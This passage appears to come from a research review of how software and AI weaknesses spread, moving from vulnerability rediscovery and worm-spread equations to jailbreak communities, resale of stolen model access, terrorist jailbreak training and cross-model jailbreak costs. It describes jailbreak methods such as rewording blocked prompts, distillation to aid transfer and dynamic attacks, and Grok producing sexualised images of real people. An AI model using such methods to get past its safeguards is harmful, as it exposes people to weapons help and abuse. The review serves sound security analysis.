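
These are corrected figures. In the first version, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicate reports. Many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same bug twice, or from one person filing two reports. When they checked the duplicates by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. They had also suggested in July that rediscovery of the US government's secret vulnerabilities might account for up to a third of the zero-day vulnerabilities detected each year, but they dropped this estimate from the revision.

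The gap between the two studies is wider than their figures of 12.7% and 5.7% suggest. A second party reported 6.9% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 13.9% of the Android ones within one month of the first report. RAND's figure for three months was below 1%.

Most of the difference probably comes from who was searching and for what. BUSBY's specialists wanted vulnerabilities that would support a working exploit, and they had good reason to look where others did not. The people who report bugs in Chrome and Android work on the same few products, often with the same tools. Many use fuzzers, which feed a program junk data until it crashes. When Google's fuzzers and an outsider found the same vulnerability, Herr and colleagues counted it as a rediscovery, reasoning that criminals can run fuzzers too. Their sample also contains only vulnerabilities that someone had already found and reported,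 so it favours those that are easy to find, whereas BUSBY's vulnerabilities had to stay out of public view long enough to enter a secret collection.

The studies also count different events. RAND counted a rediscovery when a secret vulnerability became public. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) explains that this misses the case critics of government stockpiles fear most, in which a rival agency or a criminal finds the same vulnerability and also keeps it secret. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if the finder reported it before the patch came out, since there is little reason to report a vulnerability that is already public.

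Other rediscoveries are missing from the data because the records are incomplete. The Heartbleed vulnerability was in OpenSSL, which then protected much of the web's traffic. It had been there for about two years when a Google engineer and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the engineer, so the data omit the best-known rediscovery of the period.

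RAND's median annual rate of 5.7% may also understate how quickly secret vulnerabilities became public. Ablon's survival analysis estimated a one-in-four chance that a vulnerability would become public within about 18 months, a much faster rate. The estimates may differ partly because a median gives no extra weight to the years in which the group lost many vulnerabilities at once.

Herr and colleagues' figures therefore seem the better guide for a product that many people are testing, and RAND's for an obscure weakness known to specialists. If RAND's figures apply, a vendor can use the full 90 days before the disclosure deadline at little risk. In the Android figures, however, a second person finds about one in seven serious vulnerabilities within a month, and that counts only the finders who reported them.

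Secret vulnerabilities can also be stolen, which neither rate includes. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. In *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Herr and Schneier (2017) connect the argument over government stockpiles with the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks later that year, both of which used one of the agency's exploits. Microsoft had patched the vulnerability in March, two months before WannaCry. The US and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

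### Worms and the arithmetic of automatic spread

Having to choose targets limits even a quick human attacker. A worm removes this limit because every machine it infects starts searching for more. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) described this spread with an equation that biologists had long used for epidemics.

Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and a the share of them that the worm has infected. At the start of an outbreak, each infected machine finds and infects K others per hour. Later some of its attempts land on machines that already have the worm, so the rate falls to K(1 − a). The number of new infections in a short time dt is the number of infected machines, Na, multiplied by that rate:

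N da = (Na) · K(1 − a) dt

N cancels, leaving:

da/dt = K · a(1 − a)

This K is an hourly infection rate and is unrelated to K(t), the number of actors able to use a weakness. K(t) stays at one if a single person releases a worm and nobody copies it.

The solution is an S-shaped curve, a = e^{K(t−T)} / (1 + e^{K(t−T)}), where T is the time when the worm has infected half of the machines. While a is small, the infected share grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / K hours. Going from 1% to 99% takes 2 ln 99 / K, or about 9.2 / K, hours. Neither time depends on N, so for a given K, a worm takes as long to go from 1% to 99% of a thousand machines as of a million.

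The Code Red worm attacked a vulnerability in Microsoft's web server software that the security company eEye had published on 18 June 2001. The first version appeared on 13 July but spread little, because a programming error made every copy try the same list of addresses. Someone corrected the error, and the new version began spreading rapidly on 19 July. Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the hourly count of the worm's probes at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and obtained a K of about 1.8 per hour.

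At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles every 23 minutes in the early stage (0.693 / 1.8 = 0.385 hours), and the worm goes from 1% to 99% of its targets in about five hours. SpaceDaily's *Code Red Attack Signals New Phase In Globalisation Debate* (2001) reported that the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. If it had started from one machine among that many, it would have taken about four and a half hours, according to the equation, to infect the first 1% (fewer than 4,000 machines), which is nearly half the time it would have needed to reach 99%.

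The equation assumes that all infected machines search at random and equally fast, and that nobody repairs anything while the worm is spreading. But CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, observed that owners patched, restarted or blocked many infected machines during the day. The equation still fit the data closely enough to be useful, and the fit yielded an unusual measurement of patching.

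The worm stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July, as its author had programmed it to, and started again on 1 August. Its code had not changed, but K had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7. Because the worm searched for victims at random, K should fall in proportion to the share of machines still vulnerable. The drop therefore implies that a little under 40% of the machines vulnerable in July were still vulnerable less than two weeks later. Administrators had left many machines open for the month between eEye's announcement and the outbreak, and acted only after a very public attack. Even then, the worm came back every month for as long as the researchers kept watching.

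Later worms used better methods to find targets. Code Red II, which appeared in August 2001, exploited the same vulnerability as Code Red but was otherwise unrelated. It concentrated on addresses near the machine it had just infected, where other vulnerable machines were more likely to be. Nimda, in September, spread in at least five ways, including through back doors left by Code Red II. One laboratory saw Nimda's probes rise from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour.

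Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, spread much faster still. The worm fitted into one small packet of data, and an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. This corresponds to a K of roughly 290 per hour, about 160 times that of Code Red. The worm took about ten minutes to reach 90% of vulnerable machines, because its own traffic congested the network. At a constant K it would have gone from 1% to 99% in under two minutes.

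In July 2002, six months before Slammer spread, Microsoft released a patch for the vulnerability the worm exploited. No administrator could have read a warning, tested the patch and installed it within ten minutes, so the outcome depended almost entirely on who had already installed it.

### Regularities to test against later periods

The studies suggest several regularities that can be checked against AI systems.

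1. Mass attacks begin when an exploit works for people who do not understand it. In the 1990s this usually meant waiting weeks or months for a script. A jailbreak in plain English needs no script, so the wait should almost disappear.
2. Most victims of mass attacks could have installed a fix. This should remain true for self-hosted agents and plugins, but not for hosted models or prompt injection.
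3. Attackers with a secret exploit use it on few targets, and disclosure brings in the rest. If AI makes it cheap to find new exploits, attackers will have less reason to be so careful with the ones they have.
4. Rediscovery is common where many people search the same target with the same tools. It should become more common if they all use similar AI models to search.
5. Once an attack spreads by itself, repairs made during the outbreak come too late for most machines. An agent that passes hidden instructions on to other agents could spread in the same way, with K depending on how many others it contacts in an hour and how many of those obey.

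## Jailbreaks shared on forums, in private groups and for sale, from December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were soon sharing jailbreaks for it on Reddit's public forums (subreddits) and in Discord chat groups (servers), which people join through an invitation link. Anyone who read a post could try the jailbreak immediately.

Many of the first jailbreakers did it for amusement. In Fortune (2023), Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society compared them to phone phreaks and called most of what she saw "playful hacker behavior". A researcher who studied the hobby described "communal limit-testing" to PsyPost, in which people posted screenshots of chatbot failures on social media and in closed Discord channels. Others wanted the forbidden output. The ICCT (2024), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, warned that ill-intentioned users kept finding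 new jailbreaks to make material that could help them radicalise and recruit people.

### The first year's prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tracked jailbreaks shared online from December 2022 to December 2023. They searched three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts (the texts users give a model) and two existing datasets. They extracted 15,140 prompts and counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, of which 425 came from Reddit, 469 from Discord, 509 from the websites and two from the datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels users had added, such as a "jailbreak" tag. As a check, three people independently classified a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost every time.

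Of the 803 accounts that shared the jailbreaks, 632, or about 79%, did so only once. Shen and colleagues concluded that most contributors were amateurs whose prompts might not work reliably, and the comments under the posts were often about whether a prompt worked at all. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. If none of those prompts overlapped, these 3.5% of accounts supplied about 18% of the collection. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

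Nobody knows how many people used these prompts. The study counts accounts that posted, and a reader who copied a prompt left no record. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when the researchers collected their data, but only 183 accounts had posted a jailbreak there. The number of actors able to use a jailbreak, K(t), could therefore have been many times the number who published one. The study also covers only public sites and groups the researchers could join, so it misses people who shared a jailbreak only with a few friends.

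### Families of prompts and the routes they took

Most of the 1,405 prompts were adaptations of other prompts. Shen and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn each prompt into each of the others. They linked pairs with a similarity score above 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 clusters. The paper calls these clusters "communities", meaning groups of similar prompts, not of people.

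About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompt spreads when users find that it works. Their tests support this only weakly, because prompts from the small families succeeded almost as often as those from the large ones. Chance, an early start or an energetic promoter may have mattered as much as quality. Of 129 prompts sampled from the small families, 16 worked more than 95% of the time, so a developer who watched only the popular prompts would have missed some of the most effective ones.

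The oldest large family descended from a role-playing prompt called DAN, short for "do anything now". The researchers first saw it on 8 January 2023 on a subreddit for sharing prompts. About a month later, variants began to appear on other subreddits and on Discord. Families usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord carried between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites carried more than 75%. On some of these sites, users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so that a visitor could open a ready-made character and start asking questions. People increasingly used the forums to advertise these packages. Phone phreaking had changed in a similar way when people who could not whistle the right note began buying blue boxes.

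One family, which the researchers named "Anarchy", spread far more slowly. It appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found members explicitly asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The family's last prompt in the data dates from 9 September, about two and a half weeks after the family reached Reddit.

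The secrecy seems to have delayed copying by months. This is a single case, though, and other prompt families may have stayed so secret that the researchers never saw them. While the members kept quiet, fewer people could misuse the prompts, but OpenAI also had less chance to see them and respond. The older argument over software disclosure involved the same trade-off, except that here the people asking for secrecy wanted the weakness to last.

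### OpenAI's repair in November 2023

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's policies restricted, from fraud and malware to political lobbying and legal advice, and reviewed the questions by hand. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and asked a model every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 trials. A trial succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

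They ran the same test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version | Success with no jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

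The first column is high because the model answered many of the restricted questions without a jailbreak. It answered 97% of the plain questions on political lobbying, and jailbreaks lowered that figure. Jailbreaks made much more difference where the model normally refused. For questions about illegal activity, they raised the success rate from 5% to 52% on average, and to 100% with the best prompt. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

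Between June and November, the success rate of about 71% of the prompts from the large families fell below 10%, while the model still answered plain questions as before. The new version refused these prompts even when the question at the end was a simple sum. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreak text itself.

When they then changed 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average rate recovered less, rising from 10.3% to 38.8% under the most effective method, which regained about half of what the repair had removed. Beating a prompt's earlier score usually took fewer than ten rewordings, and four or fewer for the best prompts. The repair therefore blocked most people who pasted in an old prompt unchanged, but was much less effective against anyone willing to edit it a few times.

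If the November version was the first effective repair, it came 302 days after the researchers first saw the DAN prompt. That figure is only a rough measure of the delay, because they tested the versions that OpenAI sold to programmers, and OpenAI may have blocked some prompts earlier on the ChatGPT website. DAN and its close variants stopped spreading after October 2023, which the researchers attribute to continued repairs.

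The jailbreaks in the collection tended to grow longer, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released improved versions. They averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a prompt's length and its success. Later evidence suggests that jailbreaking did not come to require expertise. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than two million real conversations, some from dedicated jailbreaking groups, and did not find jailbreak attempts significantly more complex than ordinary conversation.

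### From open forums to closed groups

r/ChatGPTJailbreak went on growing for two more years. It had more than 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in late 2025, according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site. That was about 17 times its size at the time of the study. The notice cited Reddit's rule against interfering with the normal use of the site, without saying how the forum had broken it. At about the same time, X published new terms of service, effective from 15 January 2026, that prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override its safety controls.

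Many of the displaced users moved to Discord. Discord servers are harder for newcomers to find through a search engine than subreddits are, and the "Anarchy" case suggests that prompts that start there spread more slowly. The ban may therefore have slowed copying, but it also closed a place where developers could read new jailbreaks for free. No one has published a measurement of which effect was larger.

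By 2026, different platforms had taken on different roles. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes an investigation by Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks activity on social platforms. He found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, then develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, a messaging service. He added that X is used for advertising and as a gateway to the others, but called this a subjective interpretation, not a finding from the data.

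Some jailbreakers still publish everything. The best known is the anonymous Pliny the Liberator. Pliny's Discord group has more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together, according to the news site Infobae. Pliny began to publish after several companies ignored private warnings, and says the aim is to show people the risks before malicious actors exploit them. Members of Bugtraq made much the same case for full disclosure in the 1990s. Pliny has since worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and received money from the investor Marc Andreessen. In June 2026, Pliny announced a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within two days of its release.

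*Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 *New York Times* article in *The Spokesman-Review*, reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so they can use them before AI companies close the loopholes. Hoarding makes sense if developers fix jailbreaks that are published. The developer of a hosted model can block a known prompt for all users at once, so posting a jailbreak may destroy its value to the person who found it.

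Hoarding jailbreaks makes the public record a less useful guide to what attackers can do. It may also be unnecessary in some cases, because a weakness can stay open after it is reported. The same article describes a weakness in Claude's refusals that was still open weeks after the security company LayerX reported it to Anthropic. Closing it could also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

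### Paid services and stolen accounts

A person who knows a jailbreak can also sell the answers it produces. The customer types a request and gets an answer, but may never see the jailbreak prompt. Sales therefore let more people misuse the model, even though few understand the weakness and the developer has no public text to block. Shen and colleagues noted in 2023 that underground services were using jailbreak prompts on mainstream models.

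WormGPT and FraudGPT were early brands of chatbot for criminals. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that a breach of WormGPT exposed the emails, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users. This is a rare count of such a chatbot's customers, but it does not show how often they used it or what for.

The same article summarises a study by the security company Bitsight of 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Jailbreaking was still the largest AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. Mentions of the branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7%, while mentions of open-weight models rose sharply. Users on Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked these models by how readily they complied, and some removed the safety training themselves. Someone who removes the safety training no longer needs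 a jailbreak and runs no risk of a ban. Bitsight counted forum posts, and people may discuss a method much more than they use it.

The most capable models are still hosted, so an attacker also needs an account to use them. The provider can ban an account that makes suspicious requests, and heavy use is expensive. Stolen access avoids both problems because the account's owner gets the bill and any ban. This access is usually an API key, a password-like code that lets a program use a paid model. The model's safety training still applies when the key is stolen, so a criminal may also need a jailbreak.

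Microsoft brought a case against a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network's members collected credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally made public, used them to enter the customers' accounts, and altered what the AI services would do. They then resold the access with detailed instructions for making forbidden content.

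Microsoft divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. Many of the images were sexual and showed celebrities without their consent. The division was not strict; in its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that one defendant controlled a website, the program's source code repositories and a stock of stolen keys.

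In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court. The suit allowed it to seize a website the network relied on. The court filings became public in January 2025, and in February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members of the network began to blame one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Someone who emailed the lawyers claimed that a single proxy, a server that passed customers' requests through stolen accounts, had more than 3,500 users. The sender may have been a rival with a grudge, so the figure is weak evidence. Microsoft says the case disrupted the network's operations, but it has not said how many users stopped or went elsewhere.

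Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security observed between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar set up decoy AI systems on the internet and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. One part of the operation searched for unprotected AI systems, another tested them, and a marketplace resold access to more than 30 AI providers through Discord and Telegram. Attempts to break in began within hours of a system appearing in public scan results.

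Google's threat researchers found a similar division of labour later in 2026. One group breaks into companies' cloud accounts, and another runs what the researchers call an LLM mixer, which pools stolen access and rents it to subscribers. One mixer charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A supplier to this mixer used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

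Other sellers offered larger discounts, with access to leading models at up to 97% off, according to a Financial Times report summarised by LB.ua (2026). Some sellers promised a free replacement if the AI company blocked the account, so a ban only briefly interrupts their customers' access. Blocking an account does not fix the jailbreak or cut off the supply of stolen keys.

In September 2026, Google found that the numbers of people buying and selling AI accounts had risen dramatically on the underground forums it monitors, according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher. The average price had more than doubled since the start of the year. If the accounts were of similar quality, demand must have grown faster than supply.

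### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

In July 2026 newspapers around the world reported that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, had learned to jailbreak chatbots. The reports go back to one study, so their number adds little to the evidence. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the study, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), on 10 July. For it, Antonia Juelich, a researcher on terrorism and technology, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in summer 2025 and early 2026.

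Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated training sessions by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that at one session, trainers taught some 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters how to write prompts and jailbreak AI systems. The trainers also supplied laptops, set up accounts and helped afterwards when a system refused a request. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that the laptops came with encryption software and a VPN, which hides a user's location. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* says the instructors came from North Africa and from countries including Iraq and Afghanistan. Some of the training took place online, according to ASIS International, an association of security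 professionals.

The rival faction told Juelich that it had received training through other jihadist contacts, which a developer monitoring Reddit and Discord would not have seen. She concludes that armed groups were sharing knowledge of AI through the same channels they had long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics.

Both factions then set up specialist AI units, which managed paid subscriptions on several platforms and switched accounts when a company blocked one. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They sent questions to the unit or their commanders, who sent back the answers. As with a paid service, many people could benefit from a jailbreak that only a few knew how to perform. The arrangement would also keep working if a unit lost any one trained member.

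The interviews are better evidence that the training took place than that it worked. Juelich does not claim to measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities or to show that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and the published summaries mention no chat logs to compare with their accounts. Some of the members' questions were harmless enough that a chatbot might have answered them without a jailbreak. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said in the news agency report carried by Modern Ghana that the interviews fitted his own research, in which AI mostly served as a "force multiplier" for things groups already did.

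The study did not test whether the factions' methods would work on the newest safeguards, but a separate test suggests that the problem persisted. Juelich reports that on 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, described prompting ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for terrorist plans and getting viable ones from all four. Terrorism researcher Daniel Byman says in The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* that groups were "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid the safeguards of each, so one developer's fix might only send them to another system.

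### Mass production of sexual images

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, traced the images to 4chan, where users had made a game of getting past the filters on commercial image generators and encouraged one another to share tips. The news site 404 Media found a Telegram group in which members traded such images and recommended Microsoft's Designer for making them.

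Few of the people who saw the images probably knew how to make them. One post on X got more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X suspended the account. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for a couple of days. Microsoft changed Designer within days to stop the workarounds that 404 Media had reported. The change could prevent new images of the same kind but did not affect copies already in circulation. Nobody has established how many people took part in the game or how many images they made.

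Two years later, X users produced sexual images on a much larger scale. In late December 2025, X introduced a button that let people edit pictures on the site with Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. Users asked it to undress people in ordinary photographs or put them in revealing clothes, and it often did. In this report's terms, this was a flaw in the product's safeguards more than a jailbreak, because a short, direct request was often enough.

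Grok posted its images publicly, so outsiders could estimate how many were sexualised. The *New York Times* counted more than 4.4 million images posted over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The two estimates differ partly because the Center also counted men and children, and both depend on how the researchers defined a sexualised image.

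X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, 11 days after the Center's count began. On 14 January it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Microsoft had been able to block particular wordings in 2024, but X had no secret wording to block, so it had to restrict the feature itself.

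## Why one jailbreak works on many models, and how developers repair it

A jailbreak written for one company's model often works on another's, sometimes without any changes. Researchers call this transfer. Because of it, one forum post can expose several products to attack, and when one developer repairs its model, the others remain vulnerable.

### Why models share weaknesses

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described an automated search for strings of characters that made a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The search needed a model's parameters, so they ran it on open-weight models, chiefly Vicuna. The resulting strings, which looked like gibberish, also worked on hosted models whose parameters the researchers had never seen. They succeeded on most requests to GPT-3.5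 and about half of those to GPT-4, but only about 2% of those to Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and the researchers suggested that this might explain why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable.

Other researchers found that such strings often failed to transfer to new targets, as did images designed to have the same effect. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict when a jailbreak would transfer. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another AI model scored the answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful to the attacker). A jailbreak's average score was its strength on that model, and it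 counted as a success if its best score reached 0.5.

They also measured how alike the models were, using 10,000 harmless prompts. As a model processes a text, it turns it into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. For each prompt, the researchers noted which 100 other prompts had the closest representations in a given model. If G and G′ are the sets of these neighbour links in two models, their similarity is

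m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

that is, the number of links the models share divided by the number found in either. Two models that agree on 60 of every 100 neighbours have a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so low similarity does not guarantee that a model is safe from another's jailbreaks. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

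Models from one family share training data and safety training, among other things, so this correlation could have had several causes. To test similarity more directly, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, a process called distillation. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The training used only harmless requests, so an attacker could prepare this way without sending the target anything suspicious.

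The study tested models of up to 70 billion parameters without the filters that surround a commercial product. Jailbreaks also transfer to complete products, though there is less public evidence of this. CyberScoop's interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) describes jailbreaks that were found on small open-weight models and then worked directly on leading systems, but it gives no success rate.

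### The same 1,500 attacks on four companies' models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran one set of attacks against the products of four companies in June and July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the researchers collected 67 techniques from published papers, public code, and the forums and chat servers where people trade jailbreaks, and added a few of their own. A technique might be a role for the model to play, a document for it to complete or a way of disguising the request. The researchers wrote new prompts for most techniques instead of copying the originals, because they expected developers to have blocked the well-known wordings.

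The techniques combine into more than 100 million different attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) assembled another 500 by hand. They tested each attack in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Every domain had 72 harmful requests, half technical and half openly malicious. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 more if it worked on at least half. They used the full 72 only for attacks that passed both rounds. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one or more domains.

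| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert did not tailor their attacks to any model. Random and expert attacks tended to do well against the same models in the same domains, which suggests that expertise mainly helped exploit weaknesses that would also have been found by chance. The 448 attacks share many components, so they do not represent 448 separate weaknesses.

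The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. People checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. The sample included 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, and none of those was a real jailbreak.

Similarity between models does not fully explain these results. All four products faced the same techniques, but two resisted every attack, while hundreds of attacks succeeded against the other two. Timm and colleagues attribute the resistance to more than a year of work by Anthropic and OpenAI on layered safeguards, which separately check a model's inputs, internal computation and outputs. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these safeguards from that of the models' own training, but it does show that a weakness shared by several models does not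 have to appear in every product built on them.

A new version of a model does not necessarily fix its vulnerabilities in every domain. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### The price for an attacker who can switch

FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its simplest estimate is the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which comes to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for Grok's cyber domain alone.

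An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and has to be sure that it is reliable. A second estimate therefore imagines someone who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

This estimate also gives less weight to jailbreaks that are minor variations of one another.

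| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

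Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one by this method, if one exists. The dollar amounts depend on the assumptions. For example, the cost for Grok rises to between $719 and $954 in the four weak domains without the quick check on eight requests. But the ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried.

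Someone who can use any of these models will choose the cheapest. If c₁ to cₙ are the costs of breaking n models, the attacker pays

C = min(c₁, …, cₙ)

For chemical weapons, Grok is the cheapest of the four models to break, at $102. If Anthropic made Claude ten times harder to break, an attacker could still use Grok for $102. If SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, made Grok as robust as Claude, the lowest price would rise to $307, the price of breaking Gemini. It would exceed $14,200 only if both Grok and Gemini were repaired. In biology, none of the four models was broken, so switching between them would not have helped an attacker.

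The formula assumes that every model is equally useful once broken, but an attacker who needs the most capable model has fewer to choose from and may have to break the best defended one. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone build a weapon. Their dollar figures are also based on FAR.AI's own software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. Even without the formula, the terrorist groups that Daniel Byman described as mixing AI systems can notice which chatbot answers them.

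### Attackers who adapt

A model that scores zero may still have universal jailbreaks. By a standard statistical rule, finding none in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be 300,000 in a pool of 100 million attacks.

More importantly, FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which do not change in response to the target. It left out dynamic attacks, in which a program repeatedly queries a model and adjusts the attack based on its responses. These cost too much to run at that scale, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the most robust models.

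Results from other testers support this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried various jailbreaks on three Claude models that predate Fable 5, using 25 harmful biology requests. One dynamic method, boundary point jailbreaking, got 92% to 100% of its exchanges past Anthropic's latest classifier and reduced the quality of the models' work by less than 5%.

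Universal jailbreaks also worked on GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. In August, after the launch, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cited a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

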